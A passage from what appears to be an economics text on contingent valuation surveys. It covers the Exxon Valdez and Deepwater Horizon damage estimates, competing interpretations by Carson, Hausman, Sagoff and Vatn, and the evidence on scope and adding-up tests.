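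That last condition became known as the scope test and received the most attention. No purchase can confirm a stated non-use value, so the panel wanted the answers at least to be consistent with each other. People who care about birds, for example, should usually pay more to save more of them. But the panel did not say in its report how much more would be adequate.

Alaska's survey already followed most of these recommendations, although the team had designed it before the panel existed. It did not include a scope test, which would have needed a second group of respondents voting on a larger or smaller spill. Arrow and colleagues also criticized the team for not testing how its photographs affected votes, and for doing too little to check whether respondents believed Prince William Sound would recover. The survey valued ten years of protection from a future spill, while the lawsuit was about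 damage that had already happened, and the panel questioned whether the two were worth the same.

The panel's main research proposal was for the government to value a few standard oil spills of different sizes, perhaps with a jury of experts who could draw on surveys. After a new spill, researchers would ask people whether they would pay more or less to prevent it than to prevent one of the standard spills. Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, so the panel expected these comparisons to be easier and more reliable than dollar amounts.

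### The Deepwater Horizon survey

On April 20, 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon accident began a spill that released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, about 12 times as much as the Exxon Valdez had spilled. State and federal trustees commissioned a new survey under NOAA's guidance. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) reports that work on the survey began in May, before BP had capped the well. The team included Carson, Hanemann and other veterans of the Alaska survey, as well as Kevin Boyle, who had contributed to Exxon's research 20 years earlier.

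Designing and testing the Deepwater Horizon survey took more than three years. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers completed face-to-face interviews with 3,656 adults. The response rate was 48%, compared with 75% for the Exxon Valdez survey. To check whether the people they had missed differed from those they interviewed, the researchers mailed questionnaires to households where nobody had given an interview and received 1,492 replies.

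Before the interview, each household received a letter from the Department of Commerce, NOAA's parent department, about the study's importance for policy. The letter was meant to persuade people that their votes might affect what the government did and what they paid.

Respondents heard that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government acted. The proposed program would have drillers dig a relief well at the same time as the main one, so they could stop a blowout within days. In 2010, stopping the oil had taken about three months.

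Unlike the Alaska team, the researchers included a scope test by randomly giving people one of two descriptions of the damage. The smaller set of injuries covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The larger set added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Each person then voted on one of five tax amounts.

| One-time tax | Voted for, smaller set | Voted for, larger set |
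| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

At every amount, more people voted to prevent the larger set of injuries. The lower-bound mean was $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by the 112,647,215 households the sample represented gives $17.2 billion. This total includes lost recreation as well as non-use value, because the Oil Pollution Act's rules cover both.

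The Gulf's $17.2 billion is based on a mean and Alaska's $2.8 billion on a median, so the two totals are not directly comparable. A straight line between the votes at $15 and $65 puts the Gulf median for the larger set at about $58, or roughly $6.5 billion in total. The $17.2 billion also depends heavily on the 28% who voted yes at $435. They contribute about $122 of the $153 mean, which assumes that all of them would actually pay $435.

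### The 2016 settlement and BP's research program

BP settled with the federal and state governments in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resource damages, so the survey, like the one for the Exxon Valdez, was never tested at trial. The trustees had the survey's estimates by then, but the parties have kept the details of their decisions confidential, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the survey contributed. The $8.8 billion is for restoring the Gulf's natural resources, and the agreement did not adopt the survey's figure of $17.2 billion as the public's loss.

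The researchers published their results in the journal Science in April 2017. That year, McFadden and Kenneth Train edited *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, a book of critical studies that BP had funded. Its ten empirical chapters use new surveys and older data to challenge the method on several grounds, including scope and sensitivity to cost. The final chapter, *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods* (2017), argues that courts have not accepted these methods and are unlikely to do so. Leamer, who had served on the NOAA panel, was an author of another chapter.

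Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, compares the book to Exxon's campaign and suspects that the studies began as material for expert testimony. He objects that some chapters rely on low-quality samples of people who signed up for online surveys, and that the chapters sometimes contradict each other. But he praises Parsons and Myers's work on people who say yes to very high costs, which bears directly on the $122. Whitehead had a stake in the dispute too, since he had worked on a survey for the State of Florida's case against BP.

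Most of the money on both sides came from parties to the disputes. Alaska paid for the original survey, NOAA paid for the 1993 repeat, and the trustees commissioned the Gulf study. Exxon and BP paid for the two main collections of criticism. These sponsors influenced which questions researchers asked. Alaska needed a figure that would survive cross-examination, which helps explain its cautious choices, while the oil companies had most to gain from showing that no figure could be trusted. Other economists can check the arithmetic because the Alaska and Gulf teams put their data online.

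## Three views of what the survey answers mean

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about what a yes vote means. Suppose the woman in Ohio tells an interviewer that she would vote for a $40 tax to save the seabirds. Richard Carson would take this as evidence that she would pay $40 to save them. Jerry Hausman would suspect that she made up her answer on the spot and would have said much the same about any other good cause. The philosopher Mark Sagoff would accept that she firmly believes the country should not let the species die, but would object to expressing that belief as a sum of money.

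### A survey as a ballot

Carson, Hanemann and Robert Mitchell hold that a good survey offers the same kind of choice as a referendum. Few people think a referendum on a new park is meaningless because the voters have never bought a park. Carson argues that respondents who think the government may take the results into account should use the chance to influence its decision, as voters do. He and Theodore Groves worked out formal conditions under which answering truthfully is then the respondent's best choice. If they are right, answering a good survey is economic behavior, even though no money changes hands during the interview.

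At the US Department of Energy and EPA's *Workshop on Using Contingent Valuation to Measure Non-Market Values* (1994), Hanemann defended the comparison with voting. He said that people who tell market researchers they will buy something often do buy it, but later than they predicted. Voters can't put off their decision, so polls avoid this source of error. He also argued that a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than a request for a maximum. The woman in Ohio can vote on a $40 tax if she knows which of two outcomes she prefers, but to name her maximum she has to find the exact amount at which she would be indifferent between them.

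Critics often object that people cannot have clear preferences about things they have never experienced. *Contingent Valuation: Controversies and Evidence* (Carson, Flores and Meade, 2000) replies that the same objection would apply to most purchases that are not routine. Someone buying a new kind of product relies on reviews, advertising and experience with similar things, and economists still treat the purchase as evidence of what the product is worth to her.

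They also deny that it matters why she cares, since the definition of WTP takes no account of motive. They quote the economist Glenn Harrison, who calls his own utility "jolly" and leaves other people to name theirs. Carson, Flores and Meade accept that enjoying the act of giving can distort donations, but they say a tax survey would have this problem only if people enjoyed paying higher taxes whatever they got in return.

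Survey answers sometimes conflict with simple economic theory. Hanemann responded that the theory predicts less than critics suppose. It doesn't imply that a 400-page book is worth twice as much as a 200-page one, or specify how much more people should pay to save twice as many birds. Carson adds that shoppers also violate the simple theory, yet economists still use market data. At some point, he says, we have to decide whether to respect the choices people make when they have had help choosing carefully.

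Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, also defend the surveys, but more cautiously. As Carson reports, they think that surveys compare well with actual votes and that a more realistic theory explains some of the odd results. For instance, willingness to accept can exceed willingness to pay partly because someone who is unsure what a thing is worth, and expects to learn more, has reason to offer little for it now and to ask a lot before giving it up for good.

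### No preference to measure

In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), Diamond and Hausman argue that the trouble with these surveys is that respondents lack the preferences being measured. If they are right, better questionnaires will not help much. A shopper has bought bread many times and learned whether it was worth the money, but the woman in Ohio has never bought the survival of a species or lived with the result. In the earlier notation, she may have no settled *v* that ranks the birds against her income, and without one the equation does not define her WTP. She gives an answer anyway because the interviewer wants one within minutes. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) describes respondents as "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

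Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who offer money for a public good in a survey are buying moral satisfaction, and that economists should not mistake the price of that satisfaction for the value of the good. At the 1994 workshop, Peter Diamond described the motive as self-expression and pointed out that an oil spill leaves people just as able to express themselves by supporting good causes. On this view, a polluter has not taken that satisfaction away from anyone and shouldn't have to pay for it.

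Diamond also answered the point about taxes. Even if people get no glow from paying a tax, they can get one from declaring that the government should spend a lot on something they support. This is a serious problem for the argument that motives don't matter, because economists who accept any motive still need to know what the satisfaction depends on. If the satisfaction comes from giving the answer, the woman in Ohio has it by the end of the interview, whether or not the birds survive.

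Hausman illustrates his view with a thought experiment. Surveyors ask one group what they would pay to protect Prince William Sound. They tell a second group that somebody has already saved it, and ask what they would pay to protect "Prince Andrew Sound", which does not exist. They ask a third group about both together. Hausman predicts that all three figures would be similar, say $50, $50 and $55. But people with settled preferences should value the pair at about $100, apart from a small allowance for the money already spent on the first sound. In his view, the respondents would be putting a price on helping the environment, and the number of sounds would hardly affect that price.

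McFadden's work for Exxon supports the same suspicion, since a single underlying value should not change with how researchers ask about it. In a chapter of *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2017), Edward Leamer and Josh Lustig argue that a credible analysis has to allow for respondents who decide in aberrant ways, and that doing so will probably show how fragile the estimates are.

Hausman complains that defenders treat every failed study as an example of bad practice, so that no failure ever counts against the method. The complaint is fair, although some surveys are bad and nobody should judge the method by them. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to him, argues only that the debate is still open and that dismissing the method is unwarranted. Diamond made a similar concession in 1994, when he said that it is hard to show that a survey's answer is right or wrong without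 another measure of non-use value to compare it with.

### What these critics would use instead

Hausman would give the surveys no weight in public decisions. He and Diamond point out that Congress makes the final choice with or without a survey, and they would rather it did so without one. For environmental damage, he suggests habitat equivalency analysis, in which trustees appointed by the government or a court work out what it would cost to restore the environment.

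In a simplified case, oil kills 100 acres of marsh, which recovers after ten years, so the public loses 1,000 acre-years. If a newly planted marsh lasts 50 years, 20 acres will make up that loss, ignoring any discount for the delay. The polluter pays for planting the 20 acres, without anyone having to estimate what a marsh is worth.

Carson accepts replacement habitat as compensation for small injuries when the new habitat is nearby and similar to the old. For large injuries, he says, replacement has no direct connection to what the public lost. Taken to an extreme, it would let someone destroy every wetland in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. It also ignores any distress people felt while the animals were suffering. Carson compares this to telling the victim of a car crash that she has lost nothing because the doctors set her bones. Carson, Flores and Meade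 respond to the idea of leaving the matter to expert judgment by asking whose experts would decide.

### Citizens and consumers

A skier may look forward to using a new resort and still vote against building it in a national park. Sagoff (2007), in *The Economy of the Earth*, a revision of his 1988 book, separates ethical questions from economic ones and criticizes willingness to pay as a measure of value. He would say that the skier has answered two different questions, one as a consumer about what she would enjoy and one as a citizen about what the country ought to do. Other people can argue with her answer about the park, and perhaps show that it is mistaken, but they can't do that with her taste for skiing. For Sagoff, putting a price on her view about the park is a category mistake, like deciding a court case by asking what each side would pay to win.

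This makes the comparison with ballots an argument against Carson. If voters express judgments about what is right, a survey that closely imitates a ballot will collect those judgments too. *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, by Howley, Hynes and O'Donoghue, describes this as a criticism of referendum-style surveys. Carson can reply that the woman in Ohio would still give up $40. But she may consider $40 her fair share of a public duty, and that amount may be unrelated to her willingness to pay.

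The Norwegian economist Arild Vatn also rejects the idea that people have no preferences here. In *The Environment as a Commodity* (2000), he replies to Diamond and Hausman that people clearly care about nature and that inexperience is not the main obstacle. Money may be the wrong way to express what they care about. Most societies keep some things, such as friendship and the right to vote, off the market because selling them would damage them. A person who believes she holds a forest in trust for later generations may see an offer of money for it as a bribe.

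Vatn draws on work by the economist Clive Spash about people who refuse such trade-offs. Suppose someone prefers a world with the birds to one without them, whatever happens to her income. No payment would compensate her for losing the birds, so her WTA has no solution, and her WTP is everything she has. She may refuse to answer, and the researchers would learn more about her from that refusal than from a figure they could average with the others.

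Vatn also argues that to sell something, we need to know where it begins and ends, but species depend on each other and on the places they live. Someone who offers the same amount to save one Amazon butterfly as to save a hundred may have understood that both require saving the same forest. In the extreme case, an ecosystem is like a body, where losing the heart is as bad as losing the heart and the liver, so the losses do not add up. Vatn recognizes that most ecosystems can survive the loss of some parts, but nobody knows how many, which makes the value of one more part hard to define.

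He therefore wants a forum in which people reason with each other about what to protect. Spash (1997), in *Environmental management without environmental valuation?*, describes a similar democratic model that sets environmental targets through public debate. Spash sees a tension in this model, because its supporters also talk about "carrying capacity", as if scientists could work out the targets, when voters might well choose different ones.

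Sagoff's distinction has critics on both sides of the debate over cost-benefit analysis. Keat, in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994), endorses many of his arguments against cost-benefit analysis but not the framework he puts them in. Cookson, an economist, replies in *Welfare Economic Dogmas* (1996) that none of Sagoff's criticisms is fatal and that many rest on misunderstandings. Diamond told the 1994 workshop that economists had not got far in deciding whether policy should follow people's preferences or their values when the two differ.

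He also asked whether people care only about how many birds die or also about what kills them. If a nobleman tramples a peasant's crops for fun, a court can make him pay for the crops and also punish him. When survey respondents are angry at an oil company, their answers may combine compensation and punishment. A court that treated the whole sum as compensation would then be punishing the company without saying so.

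### Is some number better than none?

Around 1979, two economists at the Interior Department wrote a visitor survey for Bryce Canyon National Park. A company wanted to develop a coal field a few miles from the park. One of the economists, Abe Haspel, told the 1994 workshop that the Park Service removed all the contingent valuation questions because it feared the economists would put a value on the park. The economists valued it anyway, using what visitors had spent on travel. The day after the government decided about the coal field, he said, they received a letter complaining that they had not even tried to value the park.

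Carson's main argument for using surveys is that the alternative is to value these goods at zero. In a cost-benefit test he is right, because a benefit without a number adds nothing to the total. A flat ban on development implies the opposite, that no gain could justify harming the place. But Congress can still vote to save the birds when the total omits them, so having no number need not mean a value of zero. Vatn and Bromley (1994), in *Choices without Prices without Apologies*, argue that decisions made this way are no worse than those that rely on hypothetical valuations. Carson, Flores and Meade quote the economist David Starrett's warning that leaving such decisions to politicians risks mistakes far larger than any measurement error.

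Whether a poor number is better than none depends on what is wrong with it. Suppose a survey finds a value of $60 per household, and we know that surveys like it overstate values by at most a factor of three. The birds are then worth at least $20 per household, so a program that costs each household $10 is worth doing. But if people would have said $60 for any worthy cause, the figure contains no information about the birds and cannot be corrected. Vatn would object even if the figure exactly tracked people's concern, because he does not think a sum of money should settle the matter.

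### What each view predicts

Vatn (2004), in *Environmental Valuation and Rationality*, describes three reactions to odd survey results. Some researchers add assumptions to the standard model, others dismiss the surveys, and Vatn would use the results to improve the theory of choice. The first two reactions can be made to fit almost any single finding, so it helps to set out in advance what each view predicts. Some of these predictions are inferred from the researchers' arguments and were not made by the researchers.

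The views sometimes predict the same answers. If people offer the same amount for one species as for ten, Hausman and Vatn can both say they expected it, and only the respondents' reasons could show whose view fits better.

| Test | Surveys measure a real trade (Carson, Hanemann) | There is usually no settled preference (Diamond, Hausman) | People judge as citizens (Sagoff, Vatn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
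| Scope | People pay more for more of the good, though not always in proportion | Amounts hardly change, because people are supporting a cause | Amounts change only when the larger good raises a different moral or ecological issue |
| Truthfulness | Answers match real votes when people think the survey counts and payment is compulsory | Answers exceed real payments, because declaring support is free | Answers resemble votes more than purchases or donations |
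| Stability | Values hold up over time and change for good reasons, such as new information | Values shift with wording, order and the way of asking | Moral judgments stay firm while the dollar amounts vary |
| Protest answers | Few people protest, mostly about the tax or the program, and better design reduces the number | Protests express attitudes, as the positive amounts do | Many people protest on principle, including some who care most |

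## Do stated values respond to how much is at stake?

Suppose rats threaten two seabird colonies instead of one. If the $40 that the woman in Ohio would pay for the first colony reflects what its survival is worth to her, she should usually pay more to save both. If she is paying to support a good cause, as Hausman suspects, the number of colonies should make little difference. The scope test that the NOAA panel demanded checks whether people would pay more when more is at stake, and researchers now run it on language models too.

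### Scope, embedding and adding-up

In an external scope test, one group values a smaller amount of a good and another group values a larger amount, and neither group hears about the other amount. In an internal test, the same people value both amounts. Internal tests are easier to pass because someone who has just offered $40 for one colony can see that she ought to offer more for two.

An embedding effect occurs when people state similar values for a good and for a larger bundle that contains it. A failed scope test, in which people value two colonies about the same as one, can also be an embedding effect because the two colonies include the one. But researchers often use the term for bundles of different goods, such as a disaster program that includes rescue equipment.

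The adding-up test is stricter, because it checks the size of the difference as well as its direction:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B once A is provided and paid for).

The equation follows from the definition of willingness to pay. Let *a* be the most she would pay for the first colony, and *b* the most she would then pay for the second. In the earlier notation,

*v*(neither, *y*) = *v*(first, *y* − *a*) = *v*(both, *y* − *a* − *b*).

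With both colonies and *a* + *b* less money, she is exactly as well off as she was with neither. Her WTP for the pair is therefore *a* + *b*. These invented answers show a pass and a fail:

| What the survey offers | Passes | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First colony | $40 | $40 |
| Second colony, once the first is saved and paid for | $15 | $35 |
| Sum of the two steps | $55 | $75 |
| Both colonies together | $55 | $50 |

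The answers in both columns pass a scope test, since people offer more for two colonies than for one. But the people in the second column would pay a total of $75 for two colonies in two steps, and only $50 for both at once.

The words "once A is provided and paid for" are important because people may care less about one colony once the other is safe. If the survey asked about the second colony while the first was still doomed, people might offer $40 for that one too. The two answers would then total $80, compared with $55 for the pair, without being inconsistent.

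*A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"* (Whitehead, 2017) quotes a way to run the test that Peter Diamond proposed in 1996. Researchers had already asked people in separate surveys to value a partial and a complete cleanup of a river basin in Montana. Diamond suggested a third survey, which would tell people that the government was committed to the partial cleanup and what it would cost them, and then ask what they would pay to make the cleanup complete. He expected this amount plus the value of the partial cleanup to match the value of the complete cleanup "almost exactly". The match need not be perfect, because the cost stated in the survey will differ from the most that each person would have paid for the partial cleanup, but the discrepancy should be tiny for sums that are small relative to income.

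### How much more is enough?

The two colonies illustrate Hanemann's point that theory does not fix the size of the response. Three people could value a second colony differently and all pass an adding-up test. Someone who cares about each colony equally might pay $40 for one and $80 for two. Someone who only wants the species to survive might pay $40 for one and nothing extra for a second. A biologist who believes a single colony would die out anyway might pay almost nothing for one and a lot for two.

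We should expect people to offer more for a larger amount of a good only if they want more of it, and sometimes they don't. Carson notes that people may welcome a modest increase in the wolf population but dislike a much larger one. He adds that many people doubt the government can deliver very large projects. They may therefore offer less for a bigger program, even if they would value its result more.

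To describe the size of the response, Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in WTP for each 1% change in the amount of the good. If the number of birds doubles and WTP rises from $40 to $50, the elasticity is

ln(50/40) / ln 2 ≈ 0.32,

so 10% more birds would raise WTP by about 3%. (Some researchers divide each change by the midpoint of the two values instead of using logarithms, which gives 0.33 here.) An elasticity of 1 means that WTP rises in proportion to the good, and an elasticity of 0 means that it does not change.

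Elasticity is easy to calculate when the good has a natural quantity, such as birds or hectares. It is undefined for the two versions of the Deepwater Horizon survey because the larger version added dolphins and corals instead of increasing a single quantity. Elasticity is also a lenient standard. Whitehead simulated two simple relations between WTP and scope to find a plausible range, and all the estimates he collected from real surveys fell inside it. In a later paper he puts the likely range at zero to one. Hardly any survey that passes a scope test would fall outside that range, so elasticity is more useful for comparing surveys than for judging whether any one is sound.

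### Rescue equipment and oiled birds

Kahneman and Knetsch reported the best-known embedding result in *Valuing public goods* (1992). They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. The two groups offered about the same amount. Kahneman and Knetsch took this as evidence that people were buying moral satisfaction, which either program could provide.

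Another possible explanation is that people think of disaster preparedness as mostly rescue crews, in which case the larger program would not have seemed much larger. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, noted that the study's data contain two different embedding effects. In one, separate groups put similar values on the part and the whole. In the other, people value a good less when they have already valued a larger good that contains it.

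Carson argues that standard theory allows a program's value to depend on its place in a sequence. After paying for each program, people have less money and more of what they wanted to protect, so they should value a program more when it comes first. Politicians fight over the order of an agenda for much the same reason. But this does not explain why separate groups, each hearing about only one program, would offer the same amount for rescue equipment alone as for the whole package that includes it.

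Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments on these effects. The results generally did not fit the idea that people were enjoying a warm glow, making a contribution, or spending from a fixed budget for good causes. Baron and Greene favored the explanation that the kind of good is more prominent in people's minds than its quantity. This counts against Kahneman and Knetsch's account of the motive, but it does not make the dollar amounts more reliable, since people who overlook the quantity will give poor answers whatever their motive.

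The bird study from Exxon's research program directly tested whether the number of birds saved changed what people said they would pay. In May and June 1991, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*) recruited shoppers at two malls in Georgia to fill in a 10-to-12-minute questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that were dying in oil. The shoppers read that wire-net covers could prevent the deaths and that they would pay for the covers through higher prices. They then wrote down the most their household would pay. One group of 398 read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another of 408 read 20,000, and a third of 399 read 200,000.

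The mean answers were about $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean answer by 10%, an elasticity of about 0.02.

These averages leave out 29% of the shoppers. About 17% gave no number, 8% gave a zero that the researchers classified as a protest, and the rest of those excluded gave amounts that the researchers considered too large to be credible. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that Exxon had not influenced the team's choice of topics or how it did the research. But the team knew it might have to explain its findings to a judge or jury, so it chose simple questions that a layperson would understand.

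Carson replies that the shoppers also read what share of the population would die. In the three versions, the share was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", which implies a population of around ten million. An ecologist who read the same information might also have seen little difference among the three. Hanemann later repeated the study in a shopping mall with two groups. One read that 1% of the birds would die, and the other read 10%. The second group offered substantially more, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

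Hanemann's repeat shows that people do respond when the threat to the population changes. This supports Carson and fits Vatn's view that the amount changes when a larger loss raises a different ecological issue. But Carson's reply explains only why the three averages were alike, not why they were so high. If the shoppers thought that losing 2,000 birds out of ten million was trivial, $80 was a lot to offer to prevent it. If instead they were upset by the thought of birds dying in oil, they had good reason to care whether 2,000 or 200,000 would die. The open-ended question may partly explain the high averages, because a few large answers can raise an average. Even so, the original study's results are a problem for anyone who wants to use its dollar amounts.

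### How many surveys pass?

In 1994, Diamond and Hausman wrote that few scope tests had used separate groups, apart from those by Exxon's researchers and Kahneman. Carson responded in a 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, with more than 30 such tests. By his count, people valued the larger good significantly more in 30 of them, and most of these involved goods for which he thought passive use was important.

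Two of the surveys are particularly strong evidence that stated values respond to how much is at stake. One was about protecting the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia, and the other was about deposits of the pesticide DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles. Both used in-person interviews with the general public, and non-use value probably made up most of what people reported. Within each survey, everyone heard the same description of the ecosystem, how the program would work and how they would pay, and only the size of the good differed. In both surveys, people valued the larger good almost twice as much as the smaller one, and a difference that big would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

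These results refute the claim that people answering such surveys always ignore scope. Carson accepts that some surveys still fail, and says two kinds are especially likely to. The first kind is surveys about very small risks, which people also have trouble with when they buy insurance. The second is surveys in which people must separately value the different things one program provides, such as the protection of several endangered species. This second problem is a limitation for existence value, since the survival of a single remote species is a typical survey topic.

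James Burrows and colleagues (2017) later reviewed external scope tests for environmental goods with non-use value, in a chapter of McFadden and Train's BP-funded book, and their count was less favorable. Chung (2025) reports in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* that they found 27 of 59 studies failed, including 7 of the 11 about forests.

Whitehead has several objections to the chapter. It left out internal tests, although economists accept these in other kinds of survey. It labeled one study a failure even though the study's summary reported a pass. And many of the studies it called "mixed" had tried several statistical models to learn when the effect appeared.

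In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) recalls submitting a paper that showed which models produced a significant scope effect and which did not. A referee called this "nonsense" and the editor agreed, so the published version contained a single model, which passed the scope test. Whitehead tells the story to show that labeling a study as a pass or a fail is superficial. It also suggests that the published record may contain too many passes, because a reader of the final paper could not have known that other models failed.

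How often stated values appear to respond to the stakes depends a good deal on the choice of model. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed yes-or-no votes from 51 published studies. They found 52 comparisons between separate groups in which theory predicts which group should have the higher willingness to pay. The difference was significant and in the predicted direction in 52% of the comparisons when they used the cautious lower-bound mean, but in only 21% to 31% when they used four standard methods that fit a curve or a line to the votes.

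The lower-bound method finds more differences partly because it smooths the data. In about a fifth of the comparisons between one cost and the next, support rose with the cost. The method merges such costs until support no longer rises, which hides the irregularity and makes the estimate look more precise than it is. These percentages show that a count of passes and fails depends partly on a statistical choice unrelated to what people care about. They are not pass rates for scope tests, since only nine of the 52 comparisons were about scope.

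Larger samples reduce the problem. Asking each person several separate yes-or-no questions can also help. Whitehead and colleagues cite a study of a forest pest in which the estimates from single questions failed the scope test but those from repeated questions passed.

### The adding-up dispute

Passing a scope test also doesn't show that the difference in stated values is large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, pointed out that a scope test only shows whether the difference is bigger than chance would produce. With enough respondents, an extra dollar for twice as many birds would pass. Desvousges and his colleagues reviewed the published tests and found only three studies that made it possible to judge the size of the response. They concluded that it was too small in all three.

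One of the three was a 2009 survey by David Chapman, Hanemann and others for a damage claim over pollution in Oklahoma's Illinois River and Tenkiller Lake. They interviewed a random sample in person, presenting one version of the cleanup program to 1,093 people and another to 544. The survey passed its scope test. But Desvousges and colleagues treated the difference between the two values as what people would pay for the part of the cleanup missing from the smaller program, and argued that it was implausibly small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that this misinterpreted their survey and made the criticism invalid.

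By then the critics had run their own test. *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train 2015) adapted Chapman's questionnaire for the internet and added three new versions. One version offered the whole cleanup and the other four each offered one step of it. If people were consistent, the values of the four steps should have added up to the value of the whole. The lower-bound mean was $201 for the whole, but the means for the steps added up to $610, about three times as much. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had failed to get truthful answers or people's real preferences do not follow standard theory.

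Whitehead offered two other explanations. The first was that people valued each step as if it stood alone because, he argued, the survey did not explicitly tell them that they had already received and paid for the earlier steps. If so, the steps should add up to more than the whole, like the two separate answers of $40 for the seabird colonies. Desvousges and colleagues say their survey did convey what had already been done, and they calculated that having less money after paying for earlier steps would have only a small effect. Whitehead says he asked for the online questionnaire twice and never received it.

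His second explanation was that the data were too poor to test anything. The sample came from an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. There were about 196 people per version, spread over six costs, so each percentage rested on roughly 33 votes. In the version offering the whole cleanup, 61% voted yes at $45 and 69% voted yes at $80. When Whitehead estimated the values in other ways, the gap between the steps and the whole was no longer significant in two of three cases. One of the two gaps that were not significant was between medians. The comparisons of means, along with the original estimate, were as follows:

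| Way of estimating the mean | Whole cleanup | Sum of four steps | Is the gap significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound | $201 | $610 | Yes |
| Fitted curve, negative values allowed | about $250 | about $420 | No |
| Fitted curve, no negative values | $434 | $1,114 | Yes |

When the data are this noisy, a gap that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of consistency. The values for the separate steps still add up to 1.7 times the value for the whole in the middle row and 2.6 times in the last.

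Ecological Economics published Whitehead's comment in 2020 with a two-page reply from Desvousges and colleagues. In the blog post *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), an economist who has published on the same problem calls the reply "a very effective takedown". Desvousges and colleagues argued that Whitehead had added up four medians and compared the total with the median for the whole, although the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. They also said that once his errors were corrected, adding-up failed in every model that made theoretical sense. In 12 of 15 sets of data from Whitehead's own surveys, they found that support rose at some point as the cost went up. The share voting yes at the highest cost ranged from 14% to 53% in his data, similar to the 15% to 45% in their own.

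In his 2024 answer, Whitehead admits one mistake he calls embarrassing. In the published comment, he had treated the whole and the sum of the steps as equal if their confidence intervals overlapped. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant, as he had taught his students for years. In his earlier working paper, he had reported a significant difference for the estimates in the last row of the table.

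He then argues that the intervals were wrong. Using a method that allows for lopsided uncertainty, he finds that the whole cleanup could be worth anything from $234 to $2,062. The $1,114 for the four steps falls inside that range, so he says he cannot reject adding-up with these data. The same method puts Chapman's estimate for the whole cleanup between $245 and $328. When Whitehead also weighted the critics' sample to resemble the population, people became more likely to vote yes on one of the four steps as its cost rose.

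Whitehead has shown that the critics' data are weak, but not that the answers add up. The range is so wide that the steps could have totaled $2,000 and still passed. The "three times" figure is also weak evidence, because there were so few votes at each cost and it is unclear what people thought they were buying. Chapman's survey has better data, but it can't settle the question because it had only two versions. The critics' original point from 2012 still stands. A significant difference is not necessarily an adequate one, and even a good survey that passes a scope test may produce inconsistent values.

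Running Diamond's version of the test on a large random sample would help, but even those results might be hard to interpret. People would have to imagine that they had already paid for and received the first part of the cleanup, and then think about paying again. Carson notes that people fail adding-up tests with ordinary goods too. In a 1997 experiment by Ian Bateman and colleagues, students were inconsistent about coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. A failure therefore does not show that people lack preferences about rivers in particular.

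This is only partly reassuring. A pizza has a market price whatever the students say, but a river cleanup does not, so a survey error can directly distort the cost-benefit test. An agency that values ten small cleanups in ten separate surveys and adds up the results could greatly overstate what people would pay for all ten. Carson advises asking about the complete bundle when the government is deciding on all of it. This avoids the adding-up error, but then nobody can tell how much of the total value belongs to each part.

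### The size of the response in practice

Published scope elasticities for environmental goods range from 0.15 to 0.88, according to Chung. Doubling the good raises WTP by about 11% at the low end and about 84% at the high end. Burrows and colleagues suggested 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response. Whitehead correctly objects that economic theory justifies neither number. Still, a response near the bottom of the range should worry anyone with a particular reason to think people care about quantity.

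People may respond weakly to how much is at stake because they find it hard to picture the difference. Someone reading about 20% and 50% of the Amazon may imagine the same patch of jungle both times. In a laboratory at the London School of Economics, between December 2024 and April 2025, Chung tested two ways of making the difference visible. About half the participants wore a virtual reality headset in a room heated to 32°C, with humid air and the smell of wet soil. The others watched the same nine-minute tour on a tablet. At the end, both groups saw a satellite view that zoomed to show how much forest each of two programs would protect, and said what they would give to each.

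| Presentation | Mean for 20% of the forest | Mean for 50% of the forest | Scope elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual reality | £7.20 | £12.76 | 0.588 |
| Video | £6.27 | £10.49 | 0.576 |

The headset made people feel much more as if they were in the forest, but it made no significant difference to how strongly they responded to scope. Chung recommends video because it is cheaper. The study cannot show that video is better than text, since no group received only a written description. Each person valued both programs, so this was an internal test. Most of the 246 people in the final analysis were students.

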